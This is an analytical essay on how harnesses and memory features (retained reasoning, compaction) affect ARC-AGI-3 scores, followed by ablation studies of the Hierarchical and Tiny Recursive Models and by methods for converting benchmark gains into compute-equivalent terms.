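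$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Suppose a game has five levels. An AI matches the human baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. To save money, evaluators stop the AI on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions, because finishing the level after that would earn at most 4% of its full credit.

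Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so private reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model are not counted. Memory is therefore very valuable, because an AI that forgets what a key does must use more moves to find out again. Any harness that lets the AI plan at length or simulate the game in a program before it moves also helps.

The 135 games form three sets. The 25 public games show people what the benchmark is like. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves another 55 fully private games for a competition. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable, and the sets' order of difficulty is unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than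 the semi-private ones.

### What the first harness discarded

At first the Foundation planned to publish official scores without any harness. It gave every model the same few lines of instructions and no tools, but conceded that a model might still use hidden tools behind its maker's interface, a problem that Burnell and colleagues expect to grow.

The Foundation's reason was overfitting, meaning success that comes from preparing for one particular test. An engineer who knows the public games can write a harness that plays them perfectly, and the Foundation published one that scored 100% by replaying human moves. An engineer can also put general advice about such games into a harness. The Foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the intelligence somebody put into the harness.

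The Foundation supported the rule with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while looking at only three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked from, so the harness did help in one unseen game, though not in the other.

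The argument was also about harnesses made for the benchmark, and it left open what to do about memory features that a company builds for all its customers. Those became the issue in July 2026. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on the official test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from the same month, had called the figure "scandalous". When OpenAI examined the runs, it found that each turn went like this:

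1. The harness sent the model the current board with a record of earlier boards, moves and short notes.
2. The model reasoned privately, sometimes at length, and replied with a move and perhaps a note.
3. The harness kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

After the third step, the model could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. Even a plan it had worked out over thousands of words was gone by the next move unless it had put the plan in its note, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The fourth step removed earlier moves too. A board has 4,096 cells, and at one character per cell the record could hold no more than about 42 boards, so a discovery on the fifth move might well have been gone by the sixtieth.

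Two settings in OpenAI's API change these steps. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can read its earlier thoughts before the next move. Compaction summarizes old messages instead of dropping them, and the model continues from the summary. OpenAI trained Sol to work this way and already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

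On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings, while producing about one-sixth as many output tokens (fragments of text) with the settings. OpenAI reported that the model also spent less time thinking before each move and was much better at learning over the course of a game. The company ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but it used the same model in both conditions, and anyone can check the public games.

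The finding also casts some doubt on earlier diagnoses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 recorded runs and traced the failures to the models. The models noticed what a key did but formed no general rule, mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout, and beat a level without learning how the game worked. GPT-5.5 kept abandoning one theory of a game for another, as a model that had lost its earlier reasoning might. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for Opus 4.7. In one game it won the first level with a wrong idea of what a click did, carried that idea into the second level and never recovered.

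### ARC Prize changes its rule

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were built to solve ARC-AGI-3 or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. This could mean that different companies' models run under different conditions, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he thought it acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

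The models may already have been tested under unequal conditions. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. The Decoder's own comparison is also flawed, because it sets Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, and ARC Prize does not use the public games for official scores.

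When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games under both conditions. In what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter uses the maker's memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the scores and costs at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

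| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

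The familiar 37-point gap compares the best score in each column, and those scores came from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie within about 3 points of one another. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting only once, so there is little reason to think that high effort is better than max with the adapter. A plausible explanation for why effort matters less with the adapter is that extra reasoning helps a model reconstruct what it has forgotten, and the model forgets less when the adapter is on.

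In the bottom row, the adapter adds more than 60 points even though reasoning effort is set to none, which should leave little private reasoning for it to preserve. Either the setting does not really stop the model from reasoning, or much of the benefit comes from handling old messages better. The published runs turned on both features together, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

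The adapter also made the runs cheaper. Across the public and semi-private games, both harnesses solved the same 167 combinations of game and effort setting. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and its runs were about 3.7 times faster overall. Still, all twelve runs in the table cost more than $10,000, the limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a semi-private run. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems below that amount. ARC Prize apparently waived the limit for Astra. A spending limit is as much a test condition as a memory rule, and a reader comparing Astra with a cheaper model would want to know that it was not in force.

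ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on the same minimal interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each, a large change from a rule that kept harnesses off the official leaderboard. Its policy still turns off tools, including code execution, by default and specifically excludes web search, which could leak the semi-private games.

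The answer is sensible, but the Standard harness is less neutral than it looks. Besides learning and planning, it tests whether a model can write notes good enough to replace its own lost reasoning. Astra was very good at this, and invented a compact shorthand for object positions, inferred rules and planned moves. Part of its lead over Sol on the Standard harness may therefore come from better note-taking. That is a useful general skill, but people playing the same games did not need it because they could remember their reasoning between moves.

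### What a perfect score would prove

OpenAI presented Astra as the likely start of AGI. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with its title phrase. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Results on a set of puzzle games could support OpenAI's claim only indirectly, whichever harness the player used.

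ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is closer to what the games measure. With the Provider Adapter and max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize counts this as passing human parity by the benchmark's measure, and as meaningful progress toward generalization.

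It nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had announced at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it pointed out that the games, unlike most of the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. According to TNW, Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This position is reasonable, because failing to learn a simple game as efficiently as people do is a clear deficiency, but a system that succeeds may still be unable to learn a trade.

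### Harnesses with tools

Other developers went further and gave models programming tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished every level with the company's open-source harness. The harness writes each board to a file and adds it to a log. Opus 5 can search the log, write and run programs, and save a list of moves for the harness to carry out. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

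This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the details weaken it. Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the official 30.16% for Opus 5 but doesn't say which set of games it used. The public set has exactly 25 games and the semi-private set has 55, so the result almost certainly comes from the public games. A near-perfect score on the public games can come from copying human moves. Nothing suggests Strands Agents did this, and it published its code, but the score alone can't rule out tuning to familiar games.

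Strands Agents also describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use in production. But the published code borrows its tools from PRO-LONG, a harness from a team that had tested ARC-AGI-3 at an early stage, and the part that runs the games handles boards and moves in the benchmark's format. The harness would probably fail Chollet's test for that reason, even though its tools for searching and writing files are ordinary.

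A similar claim concerns AVO, a harness from the chip company NVIDIA. Strands Agents reports that it reached 100% with Opus 5, and TNW reports that it cleared every level. Neither report names the set of games, so the result can't yet be compared with an official score.

ARC Prize tried Astra with PRO-LONG, which gave the model an isolated place to run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a path, combat and predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This is Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal tools, and it usefully separates memory features from programming environments. People kept their own memories while they played, so a memory feature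 brings the model's conditions closer to theirs, while a programming environment takes them further away.

The first round of the competition for open-source systems ran until the end of June 2026. The winner was a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a harness by Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize, the model turned the game into Python variables and played by writing code. The harness kept dropping the oldest messages, much as the official one had, but this seems to have done less harm, perhaps because the model could keep what it needed in the program. Tufa Labs also found that the model did better when it improvised than when it was given hand-made tools. The third-placed entrant had built a lot of extra machinery, but his best run had all of it turned off.

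These results are some evidence that a broad ability, such as writing code, helps more than advice tailored to the games. They don't show that the resulting system is general, because the entrants were still building for a single benchmark, and a score reached through months of such work is weak evidence of how the system would do elsewhere.

### Scores since September

ARC Prize announced its results for the year on December 4, 2026, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports them secondhand. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it.

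If the figures are right, memory features also help models from outside OpenAI. Argon gained nearly 48 points from them, compared with about 30 for the new Astra. The leading models also now score about the same with the adapter. Astra and Argon are 2.5 points apart with it and more than 20 apart on the Standard harness. This is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep the Standard harness, although the larger gap could reflect better learning, better notes, or some of each. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

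### Advance or correction

Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, but no customer received a more capable system. People who used Sol in ChatGPT or Codex already had both settings. The official test had measured Sol in a configuration that OpenAI did not use in its own products, and the new result corrected this. A jump in July 2026 on a plot of scores by date would reflect a change in the test.

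Retained reasoning and compaction are still components, and the experiment measured what they contribute. Sol scored 25 points higher on the public games with them than without them. A developer whose software discards the model's reasoning after every step has a less capable system, and would improve it by keeping the reasoning. So these features can be a real advance over systems that lack them. The advance dates from when OpenAI built them into its products, not from when someone included them in a benchmark run.

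It is uncertain how general this advance is. In ARC-AGI-3, nearly every move depends on earlier discoveries, so it is close to an ideal showcase for memory within a task. A test of separate questions would give the system nothing to retain. Many valuable tasks, including long programming jobs and research projects, also build on earlier discoveries, so the benefit probably extends well beyond puzzles. This is an inference from how the memory features work, and the ARC-AGI-3 runs can't confirm it.

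Retained reasoning and compaction do not help with the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as most serious. Both work only within a single conversation, so a system with both would still start the new session in Hendrycks and colleagues' storage test with nothing carried over, and would get no credit for them. Burnell and colleagues' profile is neutral about mechanism, so it might still credit both settings under memory.

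The safest way to judge a component is to change one thing at a time. Comparing models requires the same harness, and comparing harnesses requires the same model and the same games. The September runs allow both comparisons for Astra, so they are more informative than any single headline figure. The vendors' results for Opus 5 allow neither, because its baseline and improved scores probably come from different games.

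The boundary will keep moving. The Foundation expects the best harness ideas to end up behind the model makers' interfaces, as happened with chain-of-thought, which means having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the Foundation's account, chain-of-thought began as a way for outside researchers to use GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached customers as part of the o1 model. If retained reasoning also moves behind those interfaces, testers may no longer be able to turn it off, and the Standard harness would then have to include it.

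## Finding which part of a design caused the gain

Changing one thing at a time is harder inside a model than in a harness, because the parts of a new design usually arrive together, and inventors tend to credit the part that gave them the idea. An ablation can check that credit. A thorough one has five steps:

1. Reproduce the score on held-out tasks.
2. Build a baseline, a plainer model for comparison, that matches the new one in size and, if possible, in compute.
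3. Swap one part at a time for something ordinary and retrain, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Vary the training conditions and the test conditions separately, because a part can help a model learn without helping the finished model answer.
5. Check for shortcuts that work only on the test in question, such as a label that identifies each problem.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good case study because several independent groups have analyzed its components. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025) as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". It has 27 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as the language model DeepSeek R1, but scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 15.8% for R1. Each task in that benchmark shows two or three pairs of colored grids, and the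 solver has two attempts to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues attributed HRM's performance to a design modeled on the brain.

### The parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM contains two small transformers. The fast module does detailed computation and the slow module is meant to plan. Each has a state, a block of numbers that it rewrites at every update:

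$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H,\, x) \ \text{(fast, repeated)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L) \ \text{(slow, once per cycle)}.$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle, $z_L$ is the fast state and $z_H$ is the slow state. In the experiments, each cycle had two fast updates and one slow update, and each pass had two cycles, or six updates. An output layer then turned the slow state into a complete answer.

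Wang and colleagues took the idea from brain areas that work at different speeds, and they checked whether the trained model resembled those areas. The slow state's activity spread over about 90 effective dimensions and the fast state's over about 30, a ratio of about 3. The corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference between its two states. Wang and colleagues called this evidence correlational, since it doesn't show that the difference helps the model solve anything.

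Outside the two modules, an outer loop feeds the states back in for another pass, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters after every pass, a method called deep supervision. The model also learns a halting signal, which estimates after each pass whether to stop.

HRM handles ARC puzzles in a more unusual way. It never sees a puzzle's example pairs while it answers. It gets one input grid and a token that identifies the puzzle, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with each token. Wang and colleagues also made 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recoloring the grids. At test time the model solves the altered copies, a program undoes the alterations, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.

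Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a plain transformer of the same size, which scored 21%. But HRM added both the hierarchy and the halting mechanism, so the comparison could not show which of them mattered.

### The score on hidden tasks

ARC Prize reran the system in August 2025 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, compared with the claimed score, which it rounds to 41%. The 9-point drop is hard to interpret because a score on only 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and nobody had matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty. ARC Prize expected a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks to fall to about 10% or lower, and it called 32% impressive for so small a model.

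HRM scored 2%, or two to three of 120 tasks, on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize did not consider this material progress.

### Replacing the hierarchy

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same 27 million parameters and kept the rest of the pipeline. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two scored the same with a single pass, and HRM scored higher with more passes, but the gap narrowed as the number of passes grew further. HRM also used more compute, so even this small lead may not come from the hierarchy.

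Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), a group at MIT, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, they removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The simpler model did as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. This largely removes the worry about compute, because the simpler model used less of it.

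### Training loops and test loops

The outer loop mattered far more. ARC Prize found that adding one round of refinement after the first pass raised the score on the public evaluation tasks by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Using the halting signal instead of always running 16 passes changed the score by only a few points. Ge and colleagues noticed that the released code does not use the signal at test time and runs all the passes. Turning it on did not improve accuracy.

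In its next experiment, ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and then allowed it fewer at test time. Limited to one pass, with no chance to revise its answers, this model still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Extra passes at test time added much less. Most of the loop's benefit on ARC-AGI-1 therefore seems to come from how it trains the parameters, though someone watching the finished system loop 16 times would probably have credited the revisions.

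This does not hold for every task. Wang and colleagues had found that extra passes at test time helped a lot on hard Sudoku puzzles but very little on ARC, where they thought most solutions need only a few transformations.

### Puzzle identifiers and training on the test's examples

HRM's training data included the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, together with 560 other tasks. The answers to the test grids stayed hidden, so this was not cheating, but it raises the question of how much HRM learned about puzzles in general. ARC Prize trained a model on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, and it reached 31%, about three-quarters of the original 41%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly trains at test time, like an earlier system, "ARC-AGI without pretraining".

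HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was absent from training, so each new puzzle requires more training. People also learn a puzzle's rule from its examples, and adjusting parameters is a legitimate way to do that, but it is slow and ties the learned rules to particular tokens. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that showing the model the examples directly had worked well with larger sets of ARC-like puzzles, but that identifiers did much better on the small official set. ARC Prize did not test this.

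The altered copies also mattered, but the model did nearly as well with 300 per task as with the reported 1,000. With 30, it came within 4% of the best result.

### A smaller model with the same loop

In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal interpreted ARC Prize's experiments as showing that deep supervision raised the score from 19% to 39%, while the hierarchical recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. She suspected that the recursion inside each pass could do much better if its design weren't based on biology.

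Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network and two states, the current answer $y$ and scratch work $z$. The network updates $z$ six times with the puzzle as input, then updates $y$ once without it. It repeats this cycle three times per pass, for up to 16 passes, as in HRM. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 (HRM scored 40.3%), 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 (HRM 5.0%) and 85.3% on a set of hard mazes (HRM 74.5%). On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with only 1,000 training examples, a variant of TRM scored 87.4% and HRM scored 55.0%.

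She also published the kind of ablation table she had found missing from the HRM paper. Each row gives the result of changing one thing in the best Sudoku model, usually to make it more like HRM.

| Change to TRM | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – |
| HRM's method of learning when to halt | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% | 5.0 |
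| No averaging of parameters over training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| Attention instead of a simpler mixing layer | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| Fewer recursions | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| Learning only from the last update of each state | 56.5% | 30.9 |

The largest loss of accuracy comes from a training shortcut. HRM saves memory by tracing errors back through only the final update of each module. Wang and colleagues justified this with a theorem about systems that have settled at a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged, but Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM rarely reaches one. TRM traces errors through all seven updates in the last round and doesn't rely on the theorem.

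TRM won first place and $50,000 in the paper category of ARC Prize's 2025 competition, according to the technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That category rewarded ideas, while a separate ranking rewarded scores, and the runner-up there reached 16.53% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM could not have entered that ranking as it stood, because its training took four high-end graphics processors more than 48 hours, well above the competition's limit, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

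### Voting and identifiers in TRM

TRM kept HRM's puzzle identifiers and its vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. In December 2025, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues examined the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize uses for verification, scoring one answer per task on the 400 public evaluation tasks (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*).

The model scored 40.00% with the full vote and 29.25% with one unaltered grid and no vote, so voting added 10.75 points. ARC Prize had found the size of the vote fairly unimportant for HRM. Both findings can be right, because ARC Prize made the pool smaller while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed the vote altogether, and the models differ. Voting is part of the harness, so any developer could add it to another model that is fast enough. TRM is very fast, processing about 130 times as many samples per second as a language model with 8 billion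 parameters on the same hardware. That speed comes from the architecture, so there is a case for giving the architecture some of the credit for the gain from voting.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also gave the model a blank identifier or the identifier of another puzzle, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They hypothesize that the identifier works like a key for looking up a stored program, which the network then runs.

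TRM's score of zero without the puzzle identifier is not strong evidence against it, because the model sees no example pairs at test time and the identifier is its only clue to the rule. A person given a colored grid with no examples would also score about zero. The result does show that the information about each puzzle is stored with the identifier, and that the network can't recover it from the grid. Training TRM with the examples in view and no identifier, then comparing the scores, would be more informative.

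Finally, they read out the model's answer after every recursion step. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first step and ended at 40.50% after the fourth. That agrees with ARC Prize's result for HRM, though Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusions to this trained copy and this benchmark.

### Reasoning or guessing

Two studies from 2026 examined HRM's internal workings as it ran. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) tested the Sudoku version. The model solved more than half of the very hard puzzles but sometimes failed on a grid with a single empty cell. On very easy grids, it often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one in later updates.

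Ren and Liu also followed individual puzzles through the passes. The average error over many puzzles shrank smoothly, but the error on a single puzzle usually stayed flat for many passes, then either dropped abruptly to zero or never reached it. The model's state tended to settle near a wrong solution that broke few Sudoku rules, then either escaped or stayed there. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning.

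Researchers increased the number and quality of the model's guesses by adding easier puzzles to its training data, having it solve nine relabeled versions of each puzzle, and taking a vote among ten copies saved at different points in training. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 96.9% with no change to the architecture.

The observations are solid, but the word "guessing" is too strong. A random guess at one of these grids would almost never be right, and a conventional solver backtracks 22 times on average to finish one. A sudden finish is also to be expected in Sudoku, because fixing one wrong digit can settle many others. Ren and Liu do establish that the passes are not a series of steady improvements, contrary to the usual picture.

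In the second study, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM on Sudoku with two transformers that loop over a single state and two models that do not refine their answers (*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, listed for 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICML). The looping models improved over 16 steps, while the models without refinement stayed flat. One of the single-state transformers slightly beat HRM on complete puzzles, so the hierarchy again showed no clear benefit.

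They then altered the states of the trained HRM. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast state had little effect. On mazes, the fast state held much of the intermediate path, and replacing it with the fast state from another maze invalidated 43–56% of valid paths from the fourth step on. These results do not fit a fixed division between a planner and a worker, and they only partly fit Jolicoeur-Martineau's account, in which the slow state is simply the answer.

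Finally, they found that simple classifiers could detect facts such as a broken Sudoku rule in the slow state with about 90% accuracy, but erasing the directions those classifiers used did no more harm than erasing random ones. This is a reason for caution about explaining such models by what can be read in them, because a network can contain information without relying on it in that form.

### Whether refinement deserves the credit

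A defender of HRM can accept all these results and still say that the architecture caused the gain. The outer loop determines which layers run again and what they carry over, so it is part of the architecture by any ordinary definition. On this view, the ablations attribute the gain to the loop instead of the hierarchy, but the loop is still part of HRM. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly suggests that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence. The Sudoku results strongly support this reading, because a plain transformer given the same 1,000 examples solved none of the puzzles.

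*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that all the top entries of 2025 used some form of refinement. It quotes ARC Prize's organizers as saying that "refinement is intelligence".

The narrow version of the reply is right, but it leaves less credit for HRM's architecture. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, already had a repeated transformer and a learned halting signal. So if the loop gets the credit, a good part of it goes to earlier work, and HRM mainly added a way to train such a loop with little compute and very little data. The gain on ARC-AGI-1 also comes mostly through training, so part of the credit belongs there rather than to the architecture.

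The broad version is weaker because the survey counts different mechanisms as refinement: a pipeline that generated 103,000 synthetic puzzles, a language model that rewrote uncertain parts of its answer 102 times, and voting among several outputs. Their success shows that checking and retrying help on ARC puzzles, but not that HRM's loop would help anywhere else. The loop also hasn't removed an obstacle that no other method removes. The same survey reports that a system combining different models scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, more than twice TRM's score, at $11.40 per task.

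### What ablation cannot show

An ablation measures how much a part contributes when the rest of the system is in place, and that contribution can change when the rest changes. The seven losses in the Sudoku table add up to 79 points, but HRM, which differs from TRM in all seven respects, scored only 32.4 points lower. Several of the changes must damage the same thing, so the individual losses are not shares of the gain.

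Parts can also need each other. For two parts $A$ and $B$, the interaction is

$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0,$$

where $S_0$ is the score with neither part, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores with one, and $S_{AB}$ is the score with both. If the gains simply add, $I$ is zero. In Ren and Liu's experiments the baseline scored 54.5%, easier training puzzles alone gave 59.9%, voting among saved copies alone gave 64.7%, and the two together gave 82.9%. That makes

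$$I = 82.9 - 64.7 - 59.9 + 54.5 = 12.8 \text{ points}.$$

The easier puzzles add 5.4 points when tested alone, but 18.2 points when included in a system that already votes.

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake when two components do the same job. Removing just one changes nothing, so the experimenter may conclude that neither matters. Something like this may have happened with HRM. Its hierarchy and outer loop both give the model more computation per puzzle, and the hierarchy's small advantage shrank as the number of passes rose.

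Removing a part from a trained network shows whether that network came to depend on it, but finding out whether the design needs the part requires retraining without it. When Rodrigues and Kang erased the slow state in a trained HRM, the share of correct Sudoku cells fell by about 19 percentage points. Yet their single-state transformer, trained from the start without a slow state, did just as well as HRM. The zero score with blank identifiers also came from a network that had already been trained, so it shows only that this network depended on the identifiers.

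Even with retraining, an ablation result may apply only to the design and task tested. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM's score on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9% with one state instead of two, while two other groups found that one state was enough in their versions of HRM. Researchers have not settled why these results differ. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a conjecture that the second state helps only by giving the network access to earlier steps, which a simple extra connection could supply. Results can also differ between tasks. The mixing layer that beat attention by 12.7 points on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes, where attention scored 85.3%. Someone who tested only on Sudoku would have had reason to remove attention, even though the model needed it for mazes.

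Testing every combination would reveal the interactions, but it takes a lot of computing time. Seven parts that can each be present or absent give 128 versions of TRM. A Sudoku run takes up to 36 hours on one graphics processor, so running all 128 one after another could take about six months. An ARC-AGI run takes three days on four larger processors, so the full set would take about a year.

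## Converting a gain into computing power and time

Ablations measure a component's effect in benchmark points, which are a poor unit for comparing components. Five points on hard Sudoku and five on a history test are different achievements, and neither shows how much closer AGI has come. Forecasters therefore estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, and then how long developers would have needed to supply that compute.

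### Matching the old design to the new one

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the first quantity the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute $C$ and without the component.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute and with the component.
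3. Estimate the compute $C'$ at which a model without the component would match the second result.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

If the old design needs five times as much compute to match the new one's performance, the gain is 5. Developers have to tune both models well for their compute budgets, because a poorly tuned baseline needs extra compute, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

The third step takes the most compute because it requires training several models of the old design at different sizes to draw a curve of performance against compute. The performance measure is often the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better.

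Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and those results often allowed only a lower bound on how much training compute a gain was worth. Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and math. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute on those tests.

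The gain depends heavily on the test. In the same survey, training a model on human examples and preferences gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions, more than 130x on some other language tests, and none on many. The gain from a retrieval method also varied widely across datasets. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve most abilities, while many components improve only a few. A large compute-equivalent gain on a single test is therefore weak evidence that a system has become more general.

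### Estimates for the whole field

Multiplying the gain by the compute a developer actually used gives effective compute:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C.$$

A laboratory using a component worth 3x can train as good a model with $10^{25}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) as it could with $3 \times 10^{25}$ using the old design. Forecasters measure all software improvements together in the same way, and usually call the result algorithmic progress.

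Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated its speed from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula for the loss $L$ in which time makes both the model and its training data count for more:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The faster the two exponential terms shrink, the less compute a later model needs for the same loss. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the factor of three that Genewein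 and colleagues report.

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, a co-author of the paper calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval also widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

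Loss on old text datasets is also far removed from what people want models to do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and then related a model's place on that scale to its training compute:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s\,(c - d)\big), \qquad c = k \ln F + q.$$

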